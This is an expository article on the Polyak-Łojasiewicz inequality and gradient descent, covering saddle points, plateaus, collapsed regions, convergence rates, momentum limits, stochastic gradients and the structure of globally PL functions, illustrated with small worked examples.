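# The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality and escape from saddle points and collapsed regions

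## Saddle points, plateaus and collapse in gradient descent

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires a function to be steep wherever its value is far above its minimum. Where it holds, gradient descent, the simplest minimisation method, converges quickly to the minimum. The inequality does not require the function to be convex (bowl-shaped), which matters because the functions minimised in training neural networks are not. But those functions have flat places far above their minimum, where the inequality fails. Much of the theory therefore concerns how much of the inequality still holds near these places, and whether that can explain how training escapes them.

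### What one step of gradient descent achieves

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The loss f(x) measures how badly the network with parameters x does on its training data, and f* is its lowest value. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of f with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the slope in that direction. The Hessian ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. The loss curves upward along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and downward along one with a negative eigenvalue.

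Gradient descent repeats the update x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t), where η is the step size, or learning rate. As η shrinks to zero, the steps approach a continuous path called the gradient flow, which solves dx/dt = −∇f(x). Theorists often study the flow first because the algebra is simpler. The loss falls along the flow at a rate of ‖∇f(x)‖².

Real steps can overshoot, so some limit on how fast the gradient changes is necessary. A function is L-smooth if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. When f has second derivatives, this keeps every eigenvalue of the Hessian between −L and L. Garrigos and Gower (2024), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, derive from it the upper bound

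f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Now let y be the point one gradient step away, y = x − η∇f(x). The middle term becomes −η‖∇f(x)‖², and the last term gives back (Lη²/2)‖∇f(x)‖². With η = 1/L, half of the gain remains:

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − ‖∇f(x_t)‖²/(2L).

This is the descent lemma, and nearly every convergence proof for gradient descent begins with it.

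With step size 1/L, each step of gradient descent on an L-smooth loss lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). The total decrease cannot exceed f(x_0) − f*, so after T steps at least one of the points visited must satisfy ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2L(f(x_0) − f*)/T. In *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) stress that this bound does not involve the number of parameters, a major advantage when there can be millions of them. But the bound applies only to the gradient, and the loss may still be far above its minimum. Smoothness implies ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − f*), so the gradient must be small when the loss is near its minimum. The converse, that the loss must be near its minimum when the gradient is small, does not follow from smoothness, and the PL inequality adds it as an assumption.

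### A network with two weights

The smallest example that shows the trouble is

f(u,v) = ½(uv − 1)².

This is the loss of a two-layer network with one weight per layer. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and is trained to return 1 for the input 1. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) works through the same example with an arbitrary positive target output instead of 1.

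The gradient is (v(uv − 1), u(uv − 1)). It vanishes only at the origin, where the loss is ½, and on the two branches of the hyperbola uv = 1, where the loss is zero. The points on the hyperbola are the minima. The Hessian has diagonal entries v² and u² and off-diagonal entries 2uv − 1, so at the origin it has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it. Its eigenvalues there are +1, along the direction (1, −1), and −1, along (1, 1). The origin is therefore a saddle point, since the loss rises from it along the first direction and falls along the second.

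Gradient flow from any point on the line u = −v converges to the saddle at the origin, because on that line the flow reduces to du/dt = −u(1 + u²), which drives u to zero. Gradient descent does the same. On the square where |u| and |v| are at most 1, the loss is L-smooth with L = 4, though no single L works for the whole plane because the curvature grows with the weights. With step size ¼ and starting point (1, −1), the initial loss is 2. By the descent lemma, the first step must reduce the loss by at least 1, and it actually reduces it by 1.22. The loss after each of the first three steps is 0.78, 0.63 and 0.56, and after ten steps it is 0.501, with a gradient of length 0.045. Every step satisfies the lemma and the gradient tends to zero, but the loss never falls below ½.

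Gradient flow from any point off that line converges to a minimum. The sign of u + v stays the same along the path and determines which branch of the hyperbola the path reaches. The difference u² − v² is also constant and determines the point on that branch, though with finite steps it is only approximately constant. The squared gradient norm is ‖∇f‖² = 2(u² + v²)f, so for a given loss, the gradient is small only when both weights are small.

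### Kinds of critical point

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. For example, x² + y² has a global minimum at the origin. A critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum is a saddle point.

A saddle is strict if the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, as x² − y² has at the origin and as f(u,v) has at its own. The way down then shows in the second derivatives. (By the eigenvalue test alone some local maxima also count as strict saddles. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, accept this, since nobody wants to end at a maximum either.)

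At a degenerate saddle, which most of the literature calls non-strict, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and a direction of descent can be found only from higher derivatives. The simplest example is x³ at zero. Adding a third layer to the two-layer example gives a more relevant case, because it turns the strict saddle at the origin into a degenerate one. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2025) considers this three-layer loss, ½(xyz − 1)². Near the origin it equals ½ − xyz plus much smaller terms, so the whole Hessian is zero there, although the loss falls as soon as all three weights grow together.

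A point where the Hessian vanishes may be a minimum rather than a saddle. Wendin and Altafini give the example of x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum, x = 0. Jin and colleagues note that telling saddles from local minima is NP-hard in general, which means no known efficient method works in every case. This is one reason many theorems cover only strict saddles.

### Plateaus and collapsed regions

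A plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss hardly changes although it is still well above its minimum. Plateaus often occur near critical points but need not contain one. In the two-weight example, the loss at (0.01, 0.01) is 0.4999 and the gradient has length 0.014, so a gradient descent step with step size ¼ lowers the loss by only about 0.00005.

Larger linear networks of the same kind can go through several plateaus in a row. According to Wendin and Altafini, such a network, when started from small weights, typically learns the input-output directions in its data one at a time, strongest first, and the loss stays nearly flat before each sharp drop. They add that nobody has yet proved when this order must occur.

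A collapsed region is defined by what the model computes rather than by the loss. It is a set of parameters where the model has lost variety: it takes the same action in every situation, gives every input the same internal vector, or computes a map of lower rank than the task needs. In the two-weight example, the collapsed region consists of the two axes, u = 0 and v = 0, where the network returns 0 for every input. The gradient is zero at the origin, but it has length 5 at (0, 5), where the model is just as collapsed and the loss is also ½. Gradient descent leaves (0, 5) at once, so it does not necessarily get stuck when a model has collapsed.

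Plateaus and collapse often occur together in practice. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on tasks such as adding neighbouring numbers in a list. The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the models tended to output the same symbol repeatedly, and their internal vectors at different output positions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly parallel). Neither effect was present before training. The attention map contains the weights that determine which inputs each output draws on. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied its useful entries by ten from the start, the similarity peaked at about 0.6 and training converged sooner. When they shrank those entries, both the collapse and the plateau lasted longer. They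 also found repetition and near-parallel vectors early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models.

Slow learning of attention is therefore a plausible common cause in those models, but the depth of a collapse does not reliably indicate how long training will stall. In *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026) studied a method that trains hidden layers by sending them the output error through fixed random matrices instead of using the true gradient. On images of handwritten digits, their network soon did as well as a predictor based only on how common each digit is, then stalled for several hundred steps. Its top-layer vectors became nearly parallel, and the variance of its activity across inputs fell to about 3% of the initial value, compared with 83% for a matching network trained with true gradients.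 Yet stronger feedback made the initial collapse deeper and the plateau shorter. Information about the digits also largely survived the collapse, but in differences too small for the output layer to use quickly. Because the updates in these experiments do not follow the gradient of the loss, the results apply to gradient descent only by analogy.

Reddy and colleagues also distinguish this early loss of variety from "neural collapse", in which the internal vectors of examples from the same class draw together late in training while those of different classes stay apart.

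### Avoiding a bad point, leaving it, and reaching the minimum

The claim that gradient descent "escapes" saddle points can mean that a run does not end at one, that it does not spend long near one, or that it goes on to a global minimum. These three claims require different assumptions to prove, and none implies the next.

Whether a run ends at a saddle depends on where it starts. Near a strict saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by roughly 1 − ηλ. Displacements shrink along upward-curving directions and grow along downward-curving ones, so a run converges to the saddle only if its initial displacement has no growing component. The starting points that meet this condition make up the saddle's stable manifold, which is the line u = −v in the two-weight example. *Distributed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2020) describes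 the stable manifold as a "repulsive" set, meaning that a path that starts slightly off it moves further away.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) formalized this picture in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*. They proved that if f is L-smooth with continuous second derivatives, the step size is below 1/L, and the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, then gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero. Musat and Boumal have since proved a similar result, without assuming L-smoothness, for a method that chooses its step size as it runs. Degenerate saddles are less predictable. On x³, gradient descent with step size 0.1 converges slowly to zero from x = 0.5, as it does from a whole interval of starting points. For ½(xyz − 1)², however, Achour and colleagues show that the gradient flow converges to the degenerate saddle at the origin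 only from a set of starting points with zero volume. Their proof rescales the function around the saddle to reveal its third-order shape.

Gradient descent can spend a very long time near a saddle even when it has probability zero of ending there. Suppose the two-weight flow starts at (1, −0.999), just off the line of starting points that lead to the saddle. Because u² − v² keeps its initial value of about 0.002, the path comes within 0.045 of the saddle before turning towards a minimum near (1, 1). A start closer to the line would bring the path even closer to the saddle. In high dimensions such delays can compound. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed smooth functions on which randomly started gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in the dimension.

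Escaping every saddle also does not guarantee reaching a global minimum. The function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has no saddles but two local minima, and gradient descent started at x = 1 settles in the higher one. Jin and colleagues state that if every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, then any critical point without a negative Hessian eigenvalue is a global minimum. The two-weight example meets both conditions, as do suitably regularised versions of several problems in matrix completion and signal recovery. Linear networks with three or more layers and squared loss meet only the first, because the origin is a degenerate saddle. A convergence proof for these networks must rule out convergence to the origin without relying on a negative eigenvalue there.

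## What the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality says and proves

A differentiable function f with lowest value f* satisfies the PL inequality if some number μ > 0 gives

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for every x.

The largest such μ is the PL constant. The PL ratio at a point x with f(x) > f* is ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2(f(x) − f*)), and the PL constant is the infimum of this ratio over all such points. L-smoothness implies that the ratio is at most L, so μ is also at most L.

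At a critical point the left side of the inequality is zero, which leaves 0 ≥ μ(f(x) − f*). Since f(x) cannot be lower than f*, the two must be equal, so every critical point of a PL function is a global minimum. The two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² violates the inequality at its saddle point. A PL function may still have many global minima, and they may form a curve or a surface.

### The convergence proof

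Suppose f is L-smooth and satisfies the PL inequality, and gradient descent runs with step size 1/L. By the descent lemma, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x_t)‖²/(2L). By the PL inequality, ‖∇f(x_t)‖² is at least 2μ(f(x_t) − f*). Substituting this gives

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − (μ/L)(f(x_t) − f*).

Subtracting f* from both sides gives

f(x_{t+1}) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(x_t) − f*),

and after T steps the gap is at most (1 − μ/L)^T times its initial value. Optimisers call this linear convergence, since the logarithm of the gap falls at least as fast as a straight line. Bringing the gap down to ε takes at most about (L/μ) log((f(x_0) − f*)/ε) steps.

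Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) give this proof in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* and point out that it is simpler than the usual proof for strongly convex functions. For any step size η below 2/L, the same argument gives the factor 1 − μη(2 − Lη), which is smallest at η = 1/L. The gap shrinks at least as fast as e^{−2μt} along the gradient flow.

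The proof uses the inequality only at the points the run visits. The run never leaves the region where the loss is no higher than at the start, so it is enough for the inequality to hold there.

Karimi and colleagues' example of a non-convex PL function is f(x) = x² + 3 sin²x, whose only minimum is f(0) = 0. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, ranges from −4 to 8, so L = 8. They give μ = 1/32, which is valid but smaller than necessary, since the lowest PL ratio is about 0.175, near x = 2.2. With μ = 0.175, each gradient descent step of size 1/8 must remove at least 2.2% of the gap to the minimum. Starting from x = 3, the loss goes from 9.06 to 7.05, 6.71, 6.39, 5.88, 4.85, 2.73, 0.41 and 0.001. The slowest steps, which cross the flattest stretch, remove just under 5%. The bound guarantees the same total reduction only after about 400 steps, instead of eight, because it applies the lowest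 PL ratio at every point.

### Three papers from 1963

Boris Polyak published the inequality in Russian in 1963, as an example of an assumption under which gradient descent converges linearly. That year Stanisław Łojasiewicz, writing in French, showed that every real-analytic function (one that equals its power series near each point) satisfies an inequality of this kind near any critical point, possibly with a different power. Leżański also published a paper in 1963, in German, that used such a condition for gradient methods in infinite-dimensional spaces.

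The name is much newer than the inequality. In November 2026, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt published a retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, after their 2016 article won a test-of-time award. They had started by asking which assumption gives the simplest proof of linear convergence for least squares, which fits a linear model by minimizing squared error. They first called their answer "strong invexity", then learned that the name was taken, and later that the condition was half a century old. One conference rejected the 2016 article, partly because of a mathematical error that they later fixed.

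The PL inequality is appealing because it can hold where strong convexity fails. In least squares with two identical input features, for example, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat along a line of solutions and is not strongly convex. The PL inequality still holds, with μ equal to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian.

### Stronger and weaker conditions

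The 2016 paper also clarified the relationships among many competing assumptions, five of which matter here. In the table, x_p is the minimiser nearest to x. Each condition requires some μ > 0, which may differ from row to row.

| Condition | Requirement for all x (and y) |
|---|---|
| Strong convexity | f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² |
| Restricted secant inequality | ⟨∇f(x), x − x_p⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x_p‖² |
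| Error bound | ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ μ‖x − x_p‖ |
| PL inequality | ½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) |
| Quadratic growth | f(x) − f* ≥ (μ/2)‖x − x_p‖² |

For L-smooth functions, each condition implies the ones below it, and the error bound and the PL inequality are equivalent. Minimising both sides of the strong convexity inequality over y gives the PL inequality with the same μ. The restricted secant inequality implies the error bound because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. An error bound with constant m gives a PL constant of at least m²/L, because smoothness limits f(x) − f* to at most (L/2)‖x − x_p‖².

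PL also implies quadratic growth. Along the gradient flow, √(f − f*) falls by at least √(μ/2) per unit of distance travelled, so the path from x to a minimum has length at most √(2(f(x) − f*)/μ). The distance from x to the nearest minimiser is therefore at most this length.

The retrospective adds counterexamples, found with the help of Google's Gemini model, which show that no other implication among the five holds in general. (For convex functions, the last four are equivalent.) The easiest case to see is that quadratic growth does not imply PL. The function with f(0) = 0 and derivative x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1) grows quadratically away from its only minimum, at zero, but its slope is also zero at x = 2, where its value is about 0.84. Gradient descent with step size 1/L, started to the right of 2, converges to 2. Quadratic growth is the only one of the five conditions that does not guarantee convergence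 to a global minimum.

Separating PL from the restricted secant inequality requires two dimensions, since in one dimension PL implies it. Karimi and colleagues use a function they call the "toilet flush", in polar coordinates:

f(r, θ) = r²(1 + ½ sin(θ − 10 log r)).

The valleys of f spiral around its minimum at the origin. At distance 1 and an angle of about −11 degrees, f decreases outward along the radius with slope −3.1, so a gradient step moves away from the solution. With L about 54 and step size 1/L, one step from this point increases the distance from 1 to 1.06 while lowering f from 0.90 to 0.73. Gradient descent still converges linearly, because the PL ratio never falls below about 0.01. The PL inequality guarantees that each step lowers the loss, but the distance to the solution may grow for a while.

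### Gradient dominance and the Łojasiewicz exponent

In 2006 Yurii Nesterov and Polyak generalised the inequality to gradient dominance,

f(x) − f* ≤ τ‖∇f(x)‖^p.

The PL inequality is the case p = 2 with τ = 1/(2μ). *Unified Convergence Theory of Stochastic and Variance-Reduced Cubic Newton Methods* (2023) notes that convex functions with a minimiser satisfy the case p = 1 on any bounded region, because f(x) − f* is at most the gradient norm times the distance to a minimiser. Nesterov and Polyak used the condition to analyse a method that also uses the Hessian. When p = 2, their method eventually converges faster than linearly, because each step leaves a gap f(x) − f* of at most a constant times the 4/3 power of the previous gap.

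Łojasiewicz's own inequality is local, and it applies at any critical point s:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c|f(x) − f(s)|^θ for x near s.

The number θ is the Łojasiewicz exponent. If s is a global minimum and θ = ½, this is the PL inequality near s with μ = c²/2. If s is a saddle, the inequality compares the loss with its value at the saddle, not with f*. The saddle of ½(uv − 1)² at the origin also has exponent ½, because near it the gradient has length about √(u² + v²) and the loss differs from ½ by about |uv|, which is at most half of u² + v². Runs that converge to this saddle therefore do so linearly, and an exponent of ½ at a critical point does not help a run leave it.

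The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition is broader still because it replaces the power with a more general function φ of the gap f(x) − f(s). It requires φ′(f(x) − f(s))‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 1 at points x near s where f(x) > f(s). Kurdyka proved it for a class that includes functions built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, and later work extended the result to functions with kinks.

The exponent θ determines how quickly the loss is guaranteed to converge. Write δ for the gap f(x) − f(s) along a gradient flow that converges to s. The loss falls at a rate of ‖∇f‖², so the inequality gives dδ/dt ≤ −c²δ^{2θ}. For θ = ½, the resulting bound on δ decays exponentially. For larger θ, it decays like a power of time, because the inequality allows the gradient to shrink faster as the gap closes. *Convergence Rates of Stochastic Zeroth-order Gradient Descent for Łojasiewicz Functions* (2022) establishes the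 same split between exponential and power-law rates for gradient descent with finite steps.

| Exponent θ | Power p = 1/θ | Decay of the gap | Example at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | zero after finitely many steps, for suitable methods | \|x\| |
| between 0 and ½ | above 2 | at least linear, for suitable methods | \|x\|^{3/2} |
| ½ | 2 | linear | x² |
| between ½ and 1 | between 1 and 2 | order t^{−1/(2θ−1)} | x⁴/4, with θ = ¾ and decay of order 1/t² |

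The first two rows apply only to functions that are not L-smooth. *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2022) proves that a non-constant L-smooth function cannot satisfy the inequality around f* with θ below ½, so the PL inequality (θ = ½) is the best case for smooth losses. Smoothness limits the gradient norm to at most √(2L) times the square root of the gap, and a smaller exponent would require a larger gradient than that near the minimum.

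Łojasiewicz's theorem guarantees that some exponent below 1 exists but does not give its value. According to *Calculus of the exponent of Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality* (2016), a general estimate of the exponent worsens rapidly as the dimension grows, so the convergence rates it yields are weak. Researchers usually find useful exponents by studying one class of functions at a time.

### A necessary condition, often with a tiny constant

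No weaker condition on a smooth function could replace the PL inequality in the convergence theorem. Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues proved that if one step of gradient descent with step size 1/L shrinks the gap by a fixed factor γ < 1 from every point of a region {f ≤ f(x_0)}, then f satisfies the PL inequality on that region. The step from x decreases f by at least (1 − γ)(f(x) − f*) by assumption, and by at most 3‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L) because f is smooth, so the PL ratio at x is at least L(1 − γ)/3. This argument applies to each point separately. If a single run shrinks the gap by this factor at every step, the same bound therefore holds at every point the run visits, but not necessarily elsewhere.

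They also improved the factor 1 − μ/L to (2L − 2μ)/(2L + μ), which cuts the number of steps by about a third when μ is small. For x² + 3 sin²x, the guaranteed progress per step rises from 2.2% to 3.3%. In November 2026, Hong and Ling analysed many steps jointly in *Multi-Step Performance Estimation for Gradient Descent under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition* and obtained better bounds for step sizes between √3/L and 2/L. The exact worst case is still unknown, because nobody has a complete test for whether a finite list of points, values and gradients could come from a smooth PL function.

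Linear convergence can still be useless in practice. When the work was presented in 2015, Francis Bach objected that μ may be so small that the ordinary, slower-looking bound for convex functions is better for any realistic number of steps. For gradient descent on ½(x² + 10⁻⁶y²) from (1, 1), L = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁶, so the PL bound on the gap after T steps is about ½e^{−T/1,000,000}. The standard bound for convex functions is 1/T, which is smaller until about 16 million steps.

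The inequality is also hard to check. A positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of the Hessian proves strong convexity, but Karimi and colleagues know of no comparably simple test for PL. The sum of two PL functions also need not be PL. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, calls the claim that the inequality holds in neural network training "a working hypothesis, not a theorem".

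### Momentum does not help in general

Nesterov's accelerated method adds momentum to gradient descent by taking each gradient at a point extrapolated from the last two iterates. On strongly convex functions, this reduces the number of steps from order (L/μ) log(1/ε) to order √(L/μ) log(1/ε). When the condition number L/μ is 10,000, the accelerated method needs roughly 100 times fewer steps.

Under the PL inequality alone, this saving is impossible. *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) constructs smooth PL functions on which every method that uses only gradients needs at least order (L/μ) log(1/ε) gradients. The variables form a chain. If a method starts at zero and moves only along gradients it has already computed, each gradient makes at most one new variable nonzero, and the gap stays large until about half of the chain is nonzero. A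 second term, which acts on each variable separately, makes the function nonconvex while keeping the PL constant of order 1/T, where T is the length of one block of the chain. A standard argument then extends the bound to all gradient methods.

The hard functions must have many variables. With a single variable, the sign of the derivative shows which side the minimum is on, so bisection takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps to find it, regardless of the condition number. In two dimensions, *Tight Heavy-Tailed Complexity Bounds for Optimizing Polyak–Łojasiewicz Objectives* (Ou and Wang, 2026) gives a method whose complexity grows only as (L/μ)^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors. Neither result helps much in training a network with millions of weights.

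Two papers from 2026 identify what PL lacks. Hermant, in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, adds the requirement

⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ a‖∇f(x)‖‖x − x*‖

for a minimiser x* and some a > 0. The number a is a lower bound on the cosine of the angle between the descent direction and the direction of the solution. The toilet flush function violates this condition, and there momentum can build up speed in the wrong direction. Hermant proves that a version of Nesterov's method with randomised parameters has a better bound than gradient descent when a exceeds (L₀/μ₀)^{1/4}√(μ/L), ignoring constant factors. Here μ₀ and L₀ are the tightest constants for which f(x) − f* lies between (μ₀/2)‖x − x*‖² and (L₀/2)‖x − x*‖².

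The threshold is low when the PL constant is small. With L/μ = 10,000 and L₀/μ₀ = 16, it is 0.02, which allows angles of up to about 89 degrees. For the continuous-time version of the method, the condition needs to hold only on a weighted average along the path. The restricted secant inequality, by contrast, does not guarantee acceleration, because Yue and colleagues' hard function satisfies it. Hermant shows that this function is strongly quasar-convex, which for smooth functions is equivalent to satisfying the restricted secant inequality.

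The other approach assumes more smoothness but adds no geometric condition. Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions*, assume continuous second derivatives and the PL inequality near a minimiser, and prove that Nesterov's method, started close enough, converges there as fast as on a strongly convex function. With L/μ = 10,000, the distance to the limit eventually shrinks by about 1.2% per step, against 0.02% for gradient descent at its best step size. The theorem applies only in a small neighbourhood of the minimum, so it does not bound the time a run spends on a plateau.

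### Stochastic gradients

Neural network training rarely uses the full gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a few randomly chosen training examples, which equals the true gradient on average but carries noise. If the noise has variance at most σ² and the step size η is at most 1/L, the expected gap after T steps satisfies

E[f(x_T) − f*] ≤ (1 − μη)^T (f(x_0) − f*) + ηLσ²/(2μ).

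The first term converges to zero linearly, as before. The second is a noise floor that taking more steps does not lower. For x² + 3 sin²x with noise of variance 1 and η = 1/8, the floor is about 2.8. A step size ten times smaller lowers it to about 0.28, but the first term then takes about ten times as many steps to decay. Shrinking the step size during the run, in proportion to 1/(μt + 2L), removes the floor and makes the error fall as 1/T.

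This form of the theorem comes from the retrospective and corrects a flaw in the 2016 paper, which assumed a bound on the stochastic gradients themselves. That assumption contradicts a global PL inequality, under which the gradient grows without limit as the loss rises.

The floor also disappears under interpolation, when the model can fit every training example exactly. All the individual gradients are then zero at the solution, so the noise fades as SGD approaches it. Karimi and colleagues credit Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt with proving in 2019 that SGD keeps its linear rate under PL in this case.

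When gradients are noisy, SGD needs more samples under weaker gradient dominance. In *Sharp Analysis of Stochastic Optimization under Global Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz Inequality*, Fatkhullin, Etesami and colleagues (2022) found that SGD needs order ε^{−(4−p)/p} samples to reach a gap of ε, where p is the power of the gradient norm in the inequality. That is 1/ε under PL (p = 2) but 1/ε³ for p = 1, a case that occurs in reinforcement learning. Their modified method reduces the variance of the gradient estimates and needs 1/ε² samples for p = 1.

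All these results assume finite variance, but measurements suggest that gradient noise in deep learning can have heavy tails, with rare and very large errors. Ou and Wang assume only that the average of the error's length to the power q is at most σ^q, for some q between 1 and 2. In high dimension, they show, the best possible number of stochastic gradients is of order

(L/μ) · [log((f(x_0) − f*)/ε) + (σ²/(με))^{q/(2(q−1))}],

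up to logarithmic factors. With finite variance (q = 2) the exponent on the noise term is 1, so halving the target gap doubles that term. With q = 1.2 the exponent is 3, and halving the gap multiplies the term by eight. Their method reaches this bound by clipping each gradient's deviation from an estimated centre. Clipping the gradient itself would introduce a bias wherever the true gradient is large, which under the PL inequality is everywhere far above the minimum.

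## Why the global inequality excludes saddle points, and how it is weakened

A function that satisfies the PL inequality everywhere has no saddle points, since all its critical points are global minima. The global inequality therefore cannot explain how gradient descent escapes saddle points, which the losses of neural networks usually have.

### The PL ratio near a saddle

For the two-weight loss f(u,v) = ½(uv − 1)², the PL ratio is

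‖∇f‖²/(2f) = u² + v²,

which is exactly the squared distance from the saddle at the origin. The ratio is at least 2 at every minimum, but it tends to zero at the saddle, so no positive constant works on the whole plane.

A small ratio does not tell us whether a run will get stuck. The ratio is 0.0002 both at (0.01, 0.01) and at (0.01, −0.01), yet gradient flow from (0.01, 0.01) reaches the minimum at (1, 1), while gradient flow from (0.01, −0.01) converges to the saddle. The difference lies in how the ratio changes along the path:

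d(u² + v²)/dt = 4uv(1 − uv).

The ratio grows while uv is between 0 and 1 and shrinks while uv is negative. The PL inequality does not account for this change, so its guarantee can be very loose even for a run that escapes. From (0.01, 0.01), the loss halves in about 4.2 units of time because the weights grow exponentially at first. The lowest ratio on that path, 0.0002, guarantees only that the loss halves within about 1,700 units.

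### The shape of a globally PL function

The absence of saddles is only part of what the global inequality implies. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, proved that every infinitely differentiable PL function on n-dimensional space has the form

f(x) = f* + ‖φ(x)‖²,

where φ is a submersion into k-dimensional space. A submersion is a smooth map whose matrix of derivatives J has full row rank at every point, so that small changes to x can move the k outputs in any direction. The number k is n minus the dimension of the set of minimisers.

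A function of this form has no saddle points. Its gradient is 2Jᵀφ(x), and since J has full row rank, the gradient vanishes only where φ(x) = 0, which is where f equals f*. The two-weight loss is also a squared function, with φ = (uv − 1)/√2, but this φ is not a submersion at the origin because its derivatives, v/√2 and u/√2, both vanish there.

The proof uses the gradient flow. Under the PL inequality every path of the flow has finite length, so each starting point x flows to a single minimiser π(x). The flow shrinks the whole space continuously onto the set of minimisers, so this set must be contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself. A line and a plane are contractible, but a circle, a sphere and a pair of separate points are not. The points that flow to any one minimiser form a k-dimensional surface on which f has a single minimum, and a change of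 coordinates turns f on that surface into a squared distance. Boumal and colleagues fit these coordinates together across all the minimisers to obtain φ.

Conversely, any contractible smooth manifold of dimension below n is diffeomorphic to the set of minimisers of some smooth PL function on n-dimensional space. From dimension three upwards, these manifolds include some that are not equivalent to ordinary Euclidean space, such as the three-dimensional Whitehead manifold. If the set of minimisers is equivalent to ordinary m-dimensional space, a smooth change of coordinates turns f − f* into a sum of n − m squares. In every case, there is a Riemannian metric under which f is convex along shortest paths. This convexity is of little direct use to an optimiser, because constructing the metric requires the end points of the gradient flow, which are the solutions that the optimiser is meant to compute.

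Having no saddles is not enough for this structure. Boumal and colleagues give the example

f(x,y) = (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)²,

whose only critical points are its two global minima, (−1, 0) and (1, 2). Two separate points are not contractible, so the PL inequality must fail somewhere, and here it fails at infinity. On the curve y = (1 + x)/x² the PL ratio is 8x², which tends to zero as x does, while the loss tends to 1.

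Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, proved that a PL function with continuous second derivatives and a bounded set of minimisers has exactly one minimiser and is strongly convex near it. There is only one minimiser because the set of minimisers is a smooth, contractible surface without edges, and the only bounded surface of this kind is a single point. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had published the result earlier in a blog post.

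The title overstates the result somewhat, and Ben Nejma adds that "essentially" refers to topology, not optimisation. The function x² + 3 sin²x is PL and strongly convex near zero, but gradient descent still has to cross its flat, non-convex stretches. An unbounded set of minimisers can also be curved. For any smooth g, the function (y − g(x))² is PL and its minimisers are the graph of g.

Continuous second derivatives are essential. Half the squared distance from x to the interval [0, 1] is PL with constant 1 and every point of the interval is a minimiser, but its second derivative jumps between 0 and 1 at the ends. More generally, Garrigos's *Square distance functions are Polyak-Łojasiewicz* (2023) shows that the squared distance to any closed set is PL in a sense that allows for kinks. Much of the variety among PL functions therefore comes from nonsmooth functions.

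The inequality must also hold everywhere to exclude critical points that are not minimisers. For (x² + y² − 1)², whose minimisers form the unit circle, the PL ratio is 8(x² + y²), so the inequality holds outside any disc around the origin but fails at the origin, which is a local maximum. Every smooth function on the plane with these minimisers violates the inequality somewhere.

### What this means for network losses

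Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt point out in their retrospective that standard network losses cannot be globally PL because they have critical points that are not global minima. For example, if a network has at least two layers, no bias terms, and a smooth activation function that is zero at zero, then setting all its weights to zero gives such a point, unless zero is the best possible output. The network outputs zero for every input, and still does when only one layer changes, so every partial derivative of the loss is zero.

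The structure theorem gives a second argument that does not require finding the critical point. The minimisers of a smooth PL function always form a connected set, but those of the two-weight loss form two separate branches of a hyperbola. The loss is therefore not PL, and neither is any other smooth function on the plane with the same minimisers.

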